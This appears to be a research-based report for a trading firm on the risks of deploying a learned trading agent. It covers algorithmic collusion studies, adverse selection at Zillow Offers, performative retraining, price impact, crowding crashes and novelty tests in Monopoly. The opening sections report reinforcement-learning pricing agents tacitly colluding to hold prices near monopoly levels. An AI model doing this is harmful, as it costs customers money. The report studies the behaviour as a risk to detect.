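*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) repeated the test with frozen policies and a grid of 20 prices. Agents that had trained together reached 70–87% on a similar profit measure. When agents came from separate runs that differed only in their random starting points, profits fell to roughly the competitive level on average, and playing longer didn't help. Further learning restored much of the lost profit but took a very long time.

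Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran the test with far more pairs. Their collusion index uses prices instead of profits:

(average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

An index of 0 means competitive prices and 1 means monopoly prices. The test had four steps:

1. Train 1,024 pairs separately, for 2 million rounds each, and freeze every policy.
2. Let each agent play its training partner and calculate the index.
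3. Match agents from different runs at random, 2,000 times.
4. Start each new match from all 225 possible states, average the long-run prices and calculate the index again.

The index was 0.669 when agents played their training partners, equivalent to an average price of about 1.78. It fell to 0.134, or a price of about 1.53, when they played opponents they had not trained with. Prices were below the competitive level in 7.4% of these new matches.

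These results agree closely with those of Calvano and colleagues, although the two indexes look different. The sales formula gives a profit gain of about 87% if both firms charge 1.78 and about 20% if both charge 1.53. Calvano and colleagues measured gains of 85% and 20% directly.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from pairs that had settled on the same price, the index still fell to 0.138, so disagreement about the right price doesn't fully explain the drop. They think it happens because agents make fewer random choices as training goes on, and so get very little practice outside their usual prices. An unfamiliar opponent soon brings them into states where the values in their table are close to guesses.

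They also question whether the agents punish undercutting. A forced price rise set off the same drop in prices as a forced cut, which would be odd if the drop were a punishment for undercutting. Undercutting for one round lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would expect. But an opponent with access to its partner's frozen policy could plan many rounds ahead and earn 17.5% more on average than the trained agent did.

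Calvano and colleagues reported an average shortfall of only 0.2% and concluded that a clever opponent could gain very little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that the earlier test covered only single deviations, while theirs allows a complete plan. This explanation is plausible because a long plan can keep the partner in states where it has hardly any training. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the possible gain was still 10.4%.

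Some agents avoid this collapse. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that agents that could see only their own last price, not their rival's, did almost exactly as well against unfamiliar opponents as with their training partners. These agents had fewer details of a particular partner to learn. However, they reached high profits only in some versions of the market. *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay* (2021) reports that another training method also keeps prices above the competitive level when agents from separate training runs meet.

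Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that agents with different training settings have difficulty coordinating on high profits for both sides, though agents that model their rivals can restore those profits.

Customers benefit when this coordination fails, and a trading firm should not want its agent to collude. But the experiments show that an agent can earn most of its extra profit by relying on a partner's habits, and that testing it with the same partner won't reveal this dependence. The same could happen if the trading firm trained its agent among artificial traders that learn alongside it. The firm's current agent trained on recorded prices, so it has never met traders who respond to its actions.

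Further learning is a realistic remedy only for agents that act often. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which coordination returned after roughly 40,000 rounds. That many rounds would take 11 hours at one round per second, but 800 years at the trading firm's 50 holding periods a year.

### When counterparties accept only the mistakes

A counterparty can hurt the agent just by turning down bad offers. Under adverse selection, the people who accept an offer are disproportionately those who know it is too generous.

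Suppose an agent's estimate of a share's value is one dollar too high half the time and one dollar too low the other half. It offers to buy for 20 cents less than its estimate. If sellers accept every offer, the agent loses 80 cents when its estimate is too high and gains $1.20 when it is too low, for an average gain of 20 cents.

Now suppose that a fraction q of sellers know the true value and refuse any offer below it. The agent's average result per offer becomes

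0.5 × (−0.80) + 0.5 × (1 − q) × 1.20 = 0.20 − 0.60q

If a third of sellers are informed, the profit disappears. If all of them are, the agent buys only when it has made a mistake and loses 80 cents on every purchase. Its estimates are correct on average in all of these cases, so a test of forecasting accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The trading firm's backtest can't detect adverse selection either, because it assumes that every order fills in full. In a real market, a limit order to buy tends to fill when the price is falling, sometimes because the sellers have bad news. The order often stays unfilled when the price rises, which is when the agent would have made money. If the agent uses market orders instead, it avoids missing those trades but pays the spread.

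If adverse selection cost 0.05% of the value of each trade, the firm would lose $2.5 million a year on its $5 billion of trades. That is more than half of the $4.4 million it can expect at a Sharpe ratio of 0.9.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, used a home-value algorithm to buy houses quickly from their owners, then renovated and resold them. On 2 November 2021, it announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers. In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about 304 million dollars because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

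Zillow bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home it bought. Zillow expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, but later reported that its inventory losses for that quarter were lower than expected.

Adverse selection is a plausible cause of Zillow Offers' failure. An owner may know about a damp basement or a noisy neighbour that the algorithm doesn't, and can compare Zillow's offer with a local agent's opinion. Owners would then accept the offers that were too high and decline the rest. In the business-school case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022) present this as one possible reason for the failure, though Zillow's announcement doesn't mention it.

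Zillow blamed its forecasts of the housing market. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated", and Fortune (2021) reports that he gave this as a main reason for overpaying. Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for months later. If price growth slowed in the meantime, every home would sell for less than expected, whether or not its owner had special knowledge. Such a change in market conditions would have lost Zillow money even if owners had accepted its offers at random.

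Zillow also couldn't renovate and resell homes fast enough. Its Homes division had revenue of $1.2 billion, below the $1.45 billion midpoint of its forecast range, and the company attributed the shortfall mainly to these limits. A backlog adds holding costs and leaves the company exposed to price changes for longer, even if the original offer wasn't too high.

Zillow could have separated adverse selection from a bad market forecast by also tracking the homes whose owners refused its offers. Suppose its offers were 2% too high on average across all the homes it bid for, but 5% too high for the homes it bought. The market forecast would then account for two percentage points of the error and adverse selection for the other three. The published results don't include this comparison, so they can't show how much of the $304 million came from each cause. Adverse selection probably contributed,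 since owners were free to refuse, but the Zillow case is not evidence of how large its effect was.

The trading firm can easily make this comparison by recording the price five days after every order, filled or not, and checking whether the filled orders did worse than the unfilled ones.

### Rematching agents before deployment

The firm can run most of the following tests in an artificial market. Unlike a longer backtest, they don't require more years of price data.

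1. **Train ten agents separately.** Give each one a different random starting point and its own group of artificial traders that learn alongside it. Then freeze all the policies.
2. **Swap the groups.** Test each agent with its own group and with the other nine, which gives 90 new combinations. Start from many different market states, and use the same random numbers before and after the swap where possible.
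3. **Add outsiders.** Include simple momentum and value traders, agents from other training methods, and traders with different costs or goals. Keep one type of outsider out of all development and use it only for the final test.
4. **Train an opponent against each frozen agent.** Luo and colleagues do an exact version of this for pricing agents: they calculate the rival's most profitable responses and choose the one that is worst for the agent. A market simulator usually has too many states for that, so the firm has to train an opponent instead. The agent's loss to this opponent is a minimum estimate of what it could lose, because a better opponent may exist.
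5. **Let counterparties refuse.** Repeat the tests with informed traders making up between zero and half of the counterparties, and record the share at which the agent's profit disappears.
6. **Train new opponents after every change to the agent.** The Go defenders beat the adversaries from their own training and then lost to new ones, so another win against the old opponents is weak evidence.

The firm should look at the worst tenth of the results as well as the average, because it can't choose the agent's opponents. If the agent makes money only with the traders it trained with, the firm should leave that profit out of its estimate for real trading. It could then retrain the agent with more varied traders or give it fewer details about each one, which helped in experiments by Eschenbaum and colleagues.

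A small drop in performance is less informative than a large one, because the artificial traders may all share a pattern of behavior that real traders lack. An agent that relies on that pattern would pass every test against them.

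## Measuring how the agent and its imitators change the market

In the tests so far, the market or the other traders changed independently of the agent. The agent can also change the market, because its orders move prices and its profits attract imitators. At 50 million dollars, the effect of its own orders is small, and the firm can estimate it fairly well. The effect of imitators could be much larger, and the firm can't see most of their positions.

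### Soros and Lucas

In Soros's account of reflexivity, traders' views move prices, and prices can then change the businesses behind the shares. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026) describes a loop in which prices influence investors' perceptions, those perceptions affect where investors put their capital, and that capital changes the fundamentals that prices should reflect. For example, a company with overpriced shares can issue new shares to buy a competitor and then report higher profits, which seem to justify the price.

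In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a narrower point about governments, now called the Lucas critique. Economic models at the time summarised how people had behaved under past policies. Lucas argued that such a model can't predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour in response to it. Suppose a central bank notices that unemployment is low when inflation is high, and deliberately creates inflation to reduce unemployment. Workers come to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages, so inflation no longer lowers unemployment.

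Lucas thought economists could solve this problem by modelling people's goals and constraints, which the policy doesn't change, and calculating their new behaviour. This approach usually assumes that people's expectations are right on average. Soros rejects that assumption. He thinks people's mistakes change the facts they are mistaken about, which leaves no fixed model to calculate from.

Both problems could affect the trading firm. Rivals may learn to trade ahead of its orders, which would be an example of the Lucas critique. The firm can partly anticipate this by training opponents against its agent. Many other investors may also buy a share because the agent's purchases pushed up its price. This is closer to what Soros describes, and its effects are much harder to calculate.

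Trading on a pattern can either weaken or strengthen it. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) argues that traders who exploit a pattern remove it. Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, model the opposite case, in which prices move closer to the models that traders use. A firm that retrains on recent prices might therefore find that its pattern has weakened, or that it has strengthened for a while because other firms are buying the same shares.

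### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this feedback mathematically. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results when somebody acts on that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes D is the same for every θ.

A firm that retrains repeatedly trains each new model on data that its previous model helped produce. A model θ* is a stable point if it has the lowest average loss on data drawn from D(θ*), so that retraining returns the same model. Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers:

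- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least that the loss curves upwards as the parameters change.
- β, the smoothness, is the fastest that the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

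Suppose the firm's model forecasts how much a share will recover after a sharp drop, and the firm buys in proportion to the forecast. The average recovery is 0.6% if the firm stays out, and 0.6% − εθ if it acts on a forecast of θ. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so retraining converges when ε is below 1. With ε = 0.5, successive forecasts are 0.60%, 0.30%, 0.45% and 0.375%, converging to 0.40%. With ε = 1.2, they are 0.60%, −0.12%, 0.74%, −0.29% and 0.95%, so the firm alternates between buying and selling short in growing amounts.

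A stable model doesn't necessarily earn the most. With ε = 0.5, the stable forecast of 0.40% is accurate, but the firm would make 12.5% more before costs if it bought as though the forecast were 0.60%. Its position would be 50% larger, while its return on each dollar would fall from 0.40% to 0.30%.

For their theorem, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. Markets break this assumption when the regime changes or when rivals learn.

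The theorem also requires small changes in the model to have small effects. Markets can violate this requirement because loss limits and lenders' demands can turn a slightly larger fall in prices into a wave of forced sales. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, because no stable point exists.

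The loss isn't strongly convex if a trader only maximises expected profit, because profit rises in proportion to the position. In another of the paper's examples, which fits a trader who has no edge left, retraining flips between the two most extreme positions however small ε is. A penalty for risk would make the loss strongly convex in this simple case. But a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the theorem still wouldn't cover the firm's agent.

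If a condition fails, retraining may still work, but it is no longer guaranteed to. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that needs no condition on D. If a suitable algorithm keeps updating a model for long enough, a random choice among all its versions is approximately stable, but few trading firms would want to choose their policy this way.

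The original theorem also covers only one learner. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) extends it to many, using a matrix of how strongly a change in each agent can shift every agent's best response. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which each round of retraining eventually multiplies a disturbance, so retraining converges if the radius is below 1.

Suppose a change by any one firm shifts every firm's best forecast, including its own, by 0.2 times as much. With four such firms the spectral radius is 0.8, and with six it is 1.2. Each firm could test its own retraining, measure a harmless effect of 0.2, and still be part of an unstable market. For a spectral radius above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove only that losses grow steadily for a time in some systems, whatever retraining rule the agents apply to their local information.

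The firm's frozen policy isn't part of this loop until the firm retrains it, but even before then, the firm pays for the price changes that the policy's orders cause.

### How far an order moves the price

Traders usually split a large order into many small ones. The square-root law estimates how far the price moves between the first and the last of them:

impact = Y · σ · √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the whole order, V is the share's daily trading volume, σ is its daily volatility and Y is a constant near 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. According to *The "double" square-root law* (2025), the impact doesn't depend on how long the trader takes to complete the order.

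The best evidence comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024). They used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019 and treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from one trader as a single large order. They estimated the price impact exponent separately for 2,299 samples, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after a system upgrade in 2015. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated data with a true exponent of 0.5 gave the same average and almost the same scatter.

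That is strong evidence for the shape of the curve, at least in Tokyo. The constant Y is less certain, since it averaged 0.84 across shares and 1.50 across traders.

In the backtest, the firm makes $15 million a year before costs on $5 billion of trades, an edge of 0.30% per trade. The table assumes a daily volatility of 2% and a constant of 1, and excludes all other costs. The last column shows the profit for every $100 million of a share's daily volume.

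| Order as a share of daily volume | Impact | Edge left | Profit in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.24% | 237 |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 2.25% | 0.30% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.63% | −0.33% | −33,200 |

Trades break even when the impact equals the edge, so √(Q/V) = 0.30/2 = 0.15 and Q/V = 2.25%. Total profit is highest at 1% of daily volume, where impact uses up two-thirds of the edge. A firm that keeps increasing its trade size until it breaks even is therefore trading at more than twice the most profitable size.

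The table's estimates are somewhat conservative because they apply the full price move to every share in the order, although the trader paid less for the first shares. If the price follows the same curve while the order executes, the average cost is two-thirds of the final impact, and the break-even size rises from 2.25% to about 5.1%. A constant of 1.5 would instead lower the table's 2.25% to 1%.

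Suppose the firm holds 500,000 dollars of stock in each of 100 companies, and each stock has a daily trading volume of 500 million dollars. Its orders are then 0.1% of daily volume. Market impact costs the firm 0.063% per trade, or 3.2 million dollars a year. The backtest's flat fee of 0.1% covers this if the spread and other charges total less than 0.037%, which is plausible for very large companies.

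If ten firms of this size send the same orders at the same time, and the law applies to their total, the impact is 0.20%. Each firm then pays 10 million dollars a year, and 22 such firms would use up almost the whole edge. At the more plausible Sharpe ratio of 0.9, the edge is only about 0.19% per trade, and nine firms are enough. The firm could still pass all its own tests, because its orders would be no larger than before.

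### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing a trillion dollars of market value (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

In a joint report that autumn, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, traced the crash to an institutional investor that wanted protection against falling prices. At 2:32 p.m. the investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

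Such a rule uses volume to measure how much the market can absorb. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, had bought many of the contracts and were trading them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This repeated trading kept volume high, so the program sold faster.

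The strength of this loop depends on how many further trades among other people, k, follow from each contract the program sells. Each contract sold adds 1 + k to volume, so the program sells 0.09 × (1 + k) more contracts in the next minute. If k is 4, that is 0.45 more contracts, and the program ends up selling about 1.8 times as fast as it would without the feedback. Sales would grow without limit only if k were above about 10. The loop probably made the crash worse, but on these assumptions it could not have caused the crash without a lot of selling by others.

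Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the official account did not convince everyone in the business. CME, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, defended the orders as legitimate hedging. It said they made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while the program ran, and that the market was already falling. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues studied the transaction records and found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell.

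In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. These explanations are compatible, and the records don't show how much each one mattered. In any case, the firm should give its order program a price limit as well as a volume target, and subtract its own trades when it measures volume.

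### What happens when others learn the strategy

Imitators usually erode a strategy more slowly. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff studied 97 published patterns that had predicted share returns. Returns from trading on these patterns were 26% lower after the original study's data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, since few investors knew about the patterns yet. They attribute the further fall to investors who read the research and traded on it.

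Other researchers broadly accept the decline but disagree about its causes. Chen and Zimmermann, in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2020), estimate that selective publication accounts for only about 12% of the original returns, which leaves more of the decline for trading to explain. Jacobs and Müller examined 241 patterns in 39 countries in *Anomalies Across the Globe* (2020) and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere can read the same journals, so publication can't be the whole explanation. Trading on these patterns may be cheaper in the US, where the firm trades.

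The firm hasn't published its strategy, but rivals can find the same pattern. McLean and Pontiff's figures imply that returns fall a further 43% after publication, since 0.42/0.74 is 0.57. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.9, the firm gains about 9.4 million dollars a year before costs. A 43% cut would reduce that to 5.3 million, or about 0.3 million after trading costs of 5 million.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, tracked one strategy from 1995 to 2007. It buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, much like an agent that buys after sharp drops. Two papers had described it in 1990. Its average daily return before costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to competition, better technology, changes in market structure and lower volatility, so it does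 not measure the effect of imitation alone.

Falling returns also encouraged funds to borrow more. A fund would have needed over four times the leverage to earn as much from this strategy in 2007 as in 1998.

### August 2007

Traders crowd into a strategy partly because each one considers how their position lowers their own return but ignores how it lowers everyone else's. *Penalize the Common Trade* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a simple game in which traders receive the same signal and every position lowers the return for all of them. In its example with ten traders, nobody makes a mistake, yet each takes a position of 0.476, which is 43% larger than the 0.333 that would be best for the group.

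This does little harm until someone has to leave. In early August 2007, many hedge funds held similar portfolios of US shares, some long and some short, which they had chosen by computer. Khandani and Lo propose the following sequence:

1. A large fund needed cash or wanted to cut its risk, perhaps because of losses on mortgage-related credit. It closed a portfolio of shares because shares were easy to sell.
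2. Its sales pushed down the shares it had owned, and its purchases pushed up the ones it had sold short. Funds with similar portfolios lost money on both sides, although the overall market hardly moved on 7 and 8 August.
3. These losses led other funds to cut their positions too, which moved prices further in the same direction.
4. Most of the selling ended by 9 August. Prices rebounded strongly on the 10th, but funds that had cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

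Khandani and Lo had no data on the funds' holdings, so they ran the simple strategy described above on that week's prices. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained 5.92% on the 10th. The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's 2006 returns. The press reported that some of the most successful funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

Khandani and Lo call these hypotheses tentative, and the rebound is the best evidence for them. If the pattern had stopped working, there would have been no reason for prices to return so quickly. In a later paper based on transaction records, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, they conclude that funds had been closing such portfolios since July, and that traders who normally provide liquidity temporarily withdrew capital from 8 August. With fewer buyers left, each sale would have moved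 prices further.

The size of the loss depended heavily on leverage. Khandani and Lo's returns assume positions of twice the trader's capital. At the firm's leverage of 1, the same portfolio would have lost 3.4%, or 1.7 million dollars, in three days and regained 1.5 million on the Friday. At leverage of 8, it would have lost 27% over the same three days. A fund with that leverage that then sold half its positions would have ended the four days down about 16%, compared with 4% if it had kept them all.

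### Hedge fund losses in 2026

The three groups of hedge funds that Goldman Sachs tracks each lost more than 0.8% on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October 2026, according to Goldman data that Reuters reported and *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) summarises. The groups are stock pickers, systematic funds that trade by computer model, and multi-strategy funds that divide their capital among many teams. From the pandemic to the end of 2025, they never all lost that much on the same day.

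The third date is a little doubtful. 许 (2026), in *今年第三次！对冲基金重现“疫情以来罕见同步暴跌”，量化基金遭遇8月以来最惨一日*, also uses Goldman data but reports that stock pickers closed down only 0.5% that day, so the count may be based on prices from earlier in the session. Systematic funds did not recover before the close and lost 3.7 standard deviations.

金融界's *对冲基金三大股票策略首次同日跌超1% 多策略平台下跌1.9%* (2026) reports, using Goldman's figures, that on 22 October stock pickers lost 1.4%, systematic funds 1.3% and multi-strategy funds 1.9%. It was the first day since the pandemic on which all three lost more than 1%. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens*, which draws on Reuters, describes funds cutting leverage and leaving crowded AI-related positions.

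November was worse. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November. Hedge funds lost more than 3% on average in the week to 20 November, bringing their loss for the month to 4%, according to JPMorgan data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*.

These losses are harder to interpret than those of August 2007, because the whole market was falling and investors had new reasons to doubt the profits from AI spending. The clearest sign of crowding came on the morning of 15 October, when the shares that hedge funds most commonly owned fell by 1.8 standard deviations and those they most commonly sold short rose by 1.2. Bad news about technology would explain the fall, but the rise suggests that funds were closing both sides of their portfolios, as in 2007.

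Another example is the forced sale by Situational Awareness, a fund with leverage of 4 that had put much of its money into popular AI-related companies such as chip makers and power suppliers. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) attributes moves of over 30% within two weeks in most AI shares to correlated selling across the crowded trade, well beyond the fund's own holdings.

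Funds that trade by fixed rules added to the selling. Volatility-control funds, which reduce their holdings when prices swing more widely, sold about 400 billion dollars of shares between mid-October and late November. Goldman expected funds that follow price trends to sell another 68 billion within five trading days, according to Bloomberg figures in Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. If such sales widen price swings, volatility-control funds have to sell more.

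Some funds still made money in October. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the main funds of Citadel and D.E. Shaw gained 1.7% and 0.7%, and Quantedge gained 7.2%. Hedgeweek's *Trend-following hedge funds suffer worst week since 2024 amid tech sell-off* reports that systematic funds were still up 18.7% for the year in late October.

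All these funds mix human and automated decisions. People choose the shares at many of them, and even at systematic funds people usually set the risk limits and can override the models. The losses are good evidence of crowding, but they don't show that learned agents failed, because none of the published figures separates those agents' trades from the rest. A learned agent with the same positions would also have lost money, however well it had learned.

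### Four checks for the firm

The firm can measure its own impact by randomly delaying half of its orders by an hour and comparing the two groups' price moves during that hour. A share with 2% daily volatility typically moves about 0.8% in an hour. With 10,000 orders a year, the comparison would have a standard error of about 0.016%, small enough to detect an impact of 0.063%. Orders a tenth of the size would have an expected impact of only 0.02%, so a year of them would give a poor estimate of the constant. Until it has better data, the firm should plan with the higher published constant of 1.5.

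That constant also gives a capacity limit. With an edge of 0.19%, total profit peaks when orders reach about 0.18% of daily volume. Without imitators, the firm could grow to roughly 90 million dollars, or less after paying the spread and other charges. With one imitator of its own size, the two together would already be slightly past the peak. Since the firm can't count its imitators, it can instead watch whether its costs rise while its order sizes stay the same.

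A firm can check for overlap by comparing its agent's daily returns with those of common strategies, such as momentum and the strategy Khandani and Lo tested, whose rule is public. If the returns move closely together, the agent would probably lose money when other funds close those trades. The firm can also look at the holdings that large US investment managers must disclose every quarter, but the disclosures can come up to 45 days late and leave out short positions and some other holdings. Funds may also overlap because they use the same AI models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites research in which language models traded alike, which left a risk that diversification could not remove.

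To test a way to reduce overlap, Benhamou and colleagues took a momentum strategy that holds three of ten funds and penalised funds that had recently moved most closely with the rest. From 2012 to July 2026, the penalty cut the maximum drawdown from 23.6% to 14.1% and left the Sharpe ratio almost unchanged, at 0.667 compared with 0.664 without it. The 95% interval for the reduction in drawdown runs from −3.3 to 18.4 percentage points, so the reduction could be luck. Prices alone also can't show whether the penalised funds were crowded or just exposed to the same news. The method is easy enough to try, but this result doesn't justify the firm taking larger positions.

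Finally, the firm should run stress tests in which other funds sell first. The square-root law with a constant of 1 would badly underestimate the danger. Under that law, if rivals holding a hundred times the firm's positions sold everything, they would trade 10% of a day's volume in each share and move prices by 0.63%. This would cost the firm about 316,000 dollars, which is as much as it gains or loses on a typical day. To reproduce the average move of 3.4% against each position in August 2007, the rivals would have to sell almost three days' volume. The 2007 portfolio included smaller companies, whose share prices are easier to move, but the lack of buyers probably mattered as well.

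The safer test is therefore to apply the 2007 losses directly, then repeat the test without the rebound, because the spreads that ruined LTCM kept widening for weeks. The firm should run both versions at every level of leverage it might use. If its lender can demand repayment after a 20% loss, a repeat of August 2007 would force the firm to sell at any leverage above about 5.8.

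## Preparing for events the model leaves out

The firm can include August 2007 in a stress test because the losses are on record. It has no record of an unknown unknown, so it needs protection that doesn't depend on predicting the event.

### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) gives the example of a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. The maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, so the loss is an ordinary cost of the business. Knight called this risk, and reserved "uncertainty" for situations, such as the launch of a new product, that are too unusual for anyone to work out the odds from similar past cases.

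Knight's uncertainty includes many events that are not unknown unknowns. Someone who launches a product, for example, can imagine that it will fail. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage drew a distinction that fits the firm's problem better. His theory of rational choice starts with a complete list of possible states of the world and the consequence of each action in each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders whether a sixth is rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. The egg's two possible states and the three actions give six consequences, all of which the cook can consider.

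Savage used the term "small world" for a situation where people can follow the proverb "look before you leap" by considering everything that might happen before they act. He thought it would be ridiculous to plan a whole life that way, because nobody can list every possibility. In *Rational Decisions* (2009), the economist Ken Binmore argues that Savage's theory, which underlies much of Bayesian statistics and economics, is valid only in small worlds. Many Bayesians apply it far more widely, as an approximation. A simulator is a small world by construction, so an agent trained in one can prepare only for the states its designers included.

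### Why training ignores a missing event

An agent that maximises expected reward compares actions by

V(a) = Σ p(s) · R(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, R(a, s) is the reward for action a in that state, and the sum covers every state in the model. A state missing from the model adds nothing to the sum, however bad it would be.

For example, the firm could pay $100,000 a year for an account with a second broker in case its first one fails. Brokers never fail in the simulator, so the second account always loses money there, and the agent learns to refuse it. If the real chance of failure is 1% a year and the account would save the firm $20 million when the first broker fails, it is worth an average of $200,000 a year, twice its cost. More training in the same simulator only makes the agent refuse the account more reliably.

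A Bayesian can reply that the firm should reserve some probability, q, for "something else". The value of an action is then (1 − q) times its value in the model, plus q times its reward if something else happens. With q at 1%, the second account is worth buying if it saves more than 10 million dollars on average when something else happens. It would save a lot if the broker failed and nothing if the exchange closed, so the firm can't calculate that average without a list of the possible events, which nobody has written. If the firm instead assumes the same large loss for every action, that loss cancels out of the comparison and the agent chooses as before.

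Even if a firm doesn't know which event will occur, it knows that most losses on shares grow with the size of the position. This is a reason to hold smaller positions, though it doesn't determine how small they should be.

### Changing the rules of Monopoly

In 2019 DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, started SAIL-ON, a programme to develop agents that can handle unfamiliar situations. Some teams built games whose rules could change during play, and others built agents that had to notice the change and cope with it. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's eight kinds of change: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. *NovPhy* (2023) applies the same scheme to physical-reasoning tasks. Several teams published results on Monopoly.

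Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe the Monopoly tests they helped to design at the University of Southern California in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. An agent plays a long series of games, for example 40, in which the first nine might follow the normal rules and the rest a changed version. Nobody tells the agent when the change will come or what it will be, and the agent can't stop to retrain. One change gives the expensive Boardwalk property a colour of its own. Players normally need every property of a colour before they can build on any of them, so the owner of Boardwalk can now build at once. Another change lengthens the tax squares, so players might have to pay the tax several times per lap.

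Such changes can badly hurt an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent's performance. In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) trained agents that won about 48% of their games against a rule-based opponent. The researchers then raised the price of some properties to $1,499, almost all of a player's starting cash, or cut some rents to zero. The win rate dropped to about 25% and recovered to about 50% only after retraining.

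An agent can detect a change by predicting the result of each move and comparing the prediction with what happens. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a player with $500 who pays a fine to leave jail. The agent expects the fine to be $50, which would leave the player $450, but observes $477. It tries every possible fine, finds that only $23 fits, and corrects its model. It then plans by simulating a few moves ahead under the corrected rules.

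The outside evaluators tested this agent on more than 60 hidden changes, in nine groups by type and difficulty. It detected every change in eight groups and 80% in the ninth, without a false alarm. In an earlier test by Peng and colleagues, it had detected 73.8%, also without false alarms. The agent missed changes in the ninth group because some show up only after a particular action, such as acquiring every green property, and it sometimes never took that action. A trading agent that has never tried to sell in a panic could miss a change in the same way.

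Thai and colleagues also compared win rates with and without the parts of the program that handle changes:

| Type of change | With adaptation | Without adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Relations | 81.9% | 68.5% |
| Interactions | 89.6% | 72.5% |

Adaptation added 7 to 17 percentage points. The agent won most of its games even without it, because it planned its moves using a model of the game and many of the changes hardly affected the best strategy.

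*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier, less successful agent. It won 76% of normal games against three opponents, but 29% after the hardest changes that added new kinds of objects or actions. The best rival team's agent won 43% of those. Detection rates ranged from 32% to 90%. One useful safeguard against bankruptcy was that the agent refused any purchase that would leave it unable to cover the highest rent it could owe in the next round. This rule needs a correct list of rents but no estimate of how likely the agent is to pay them.

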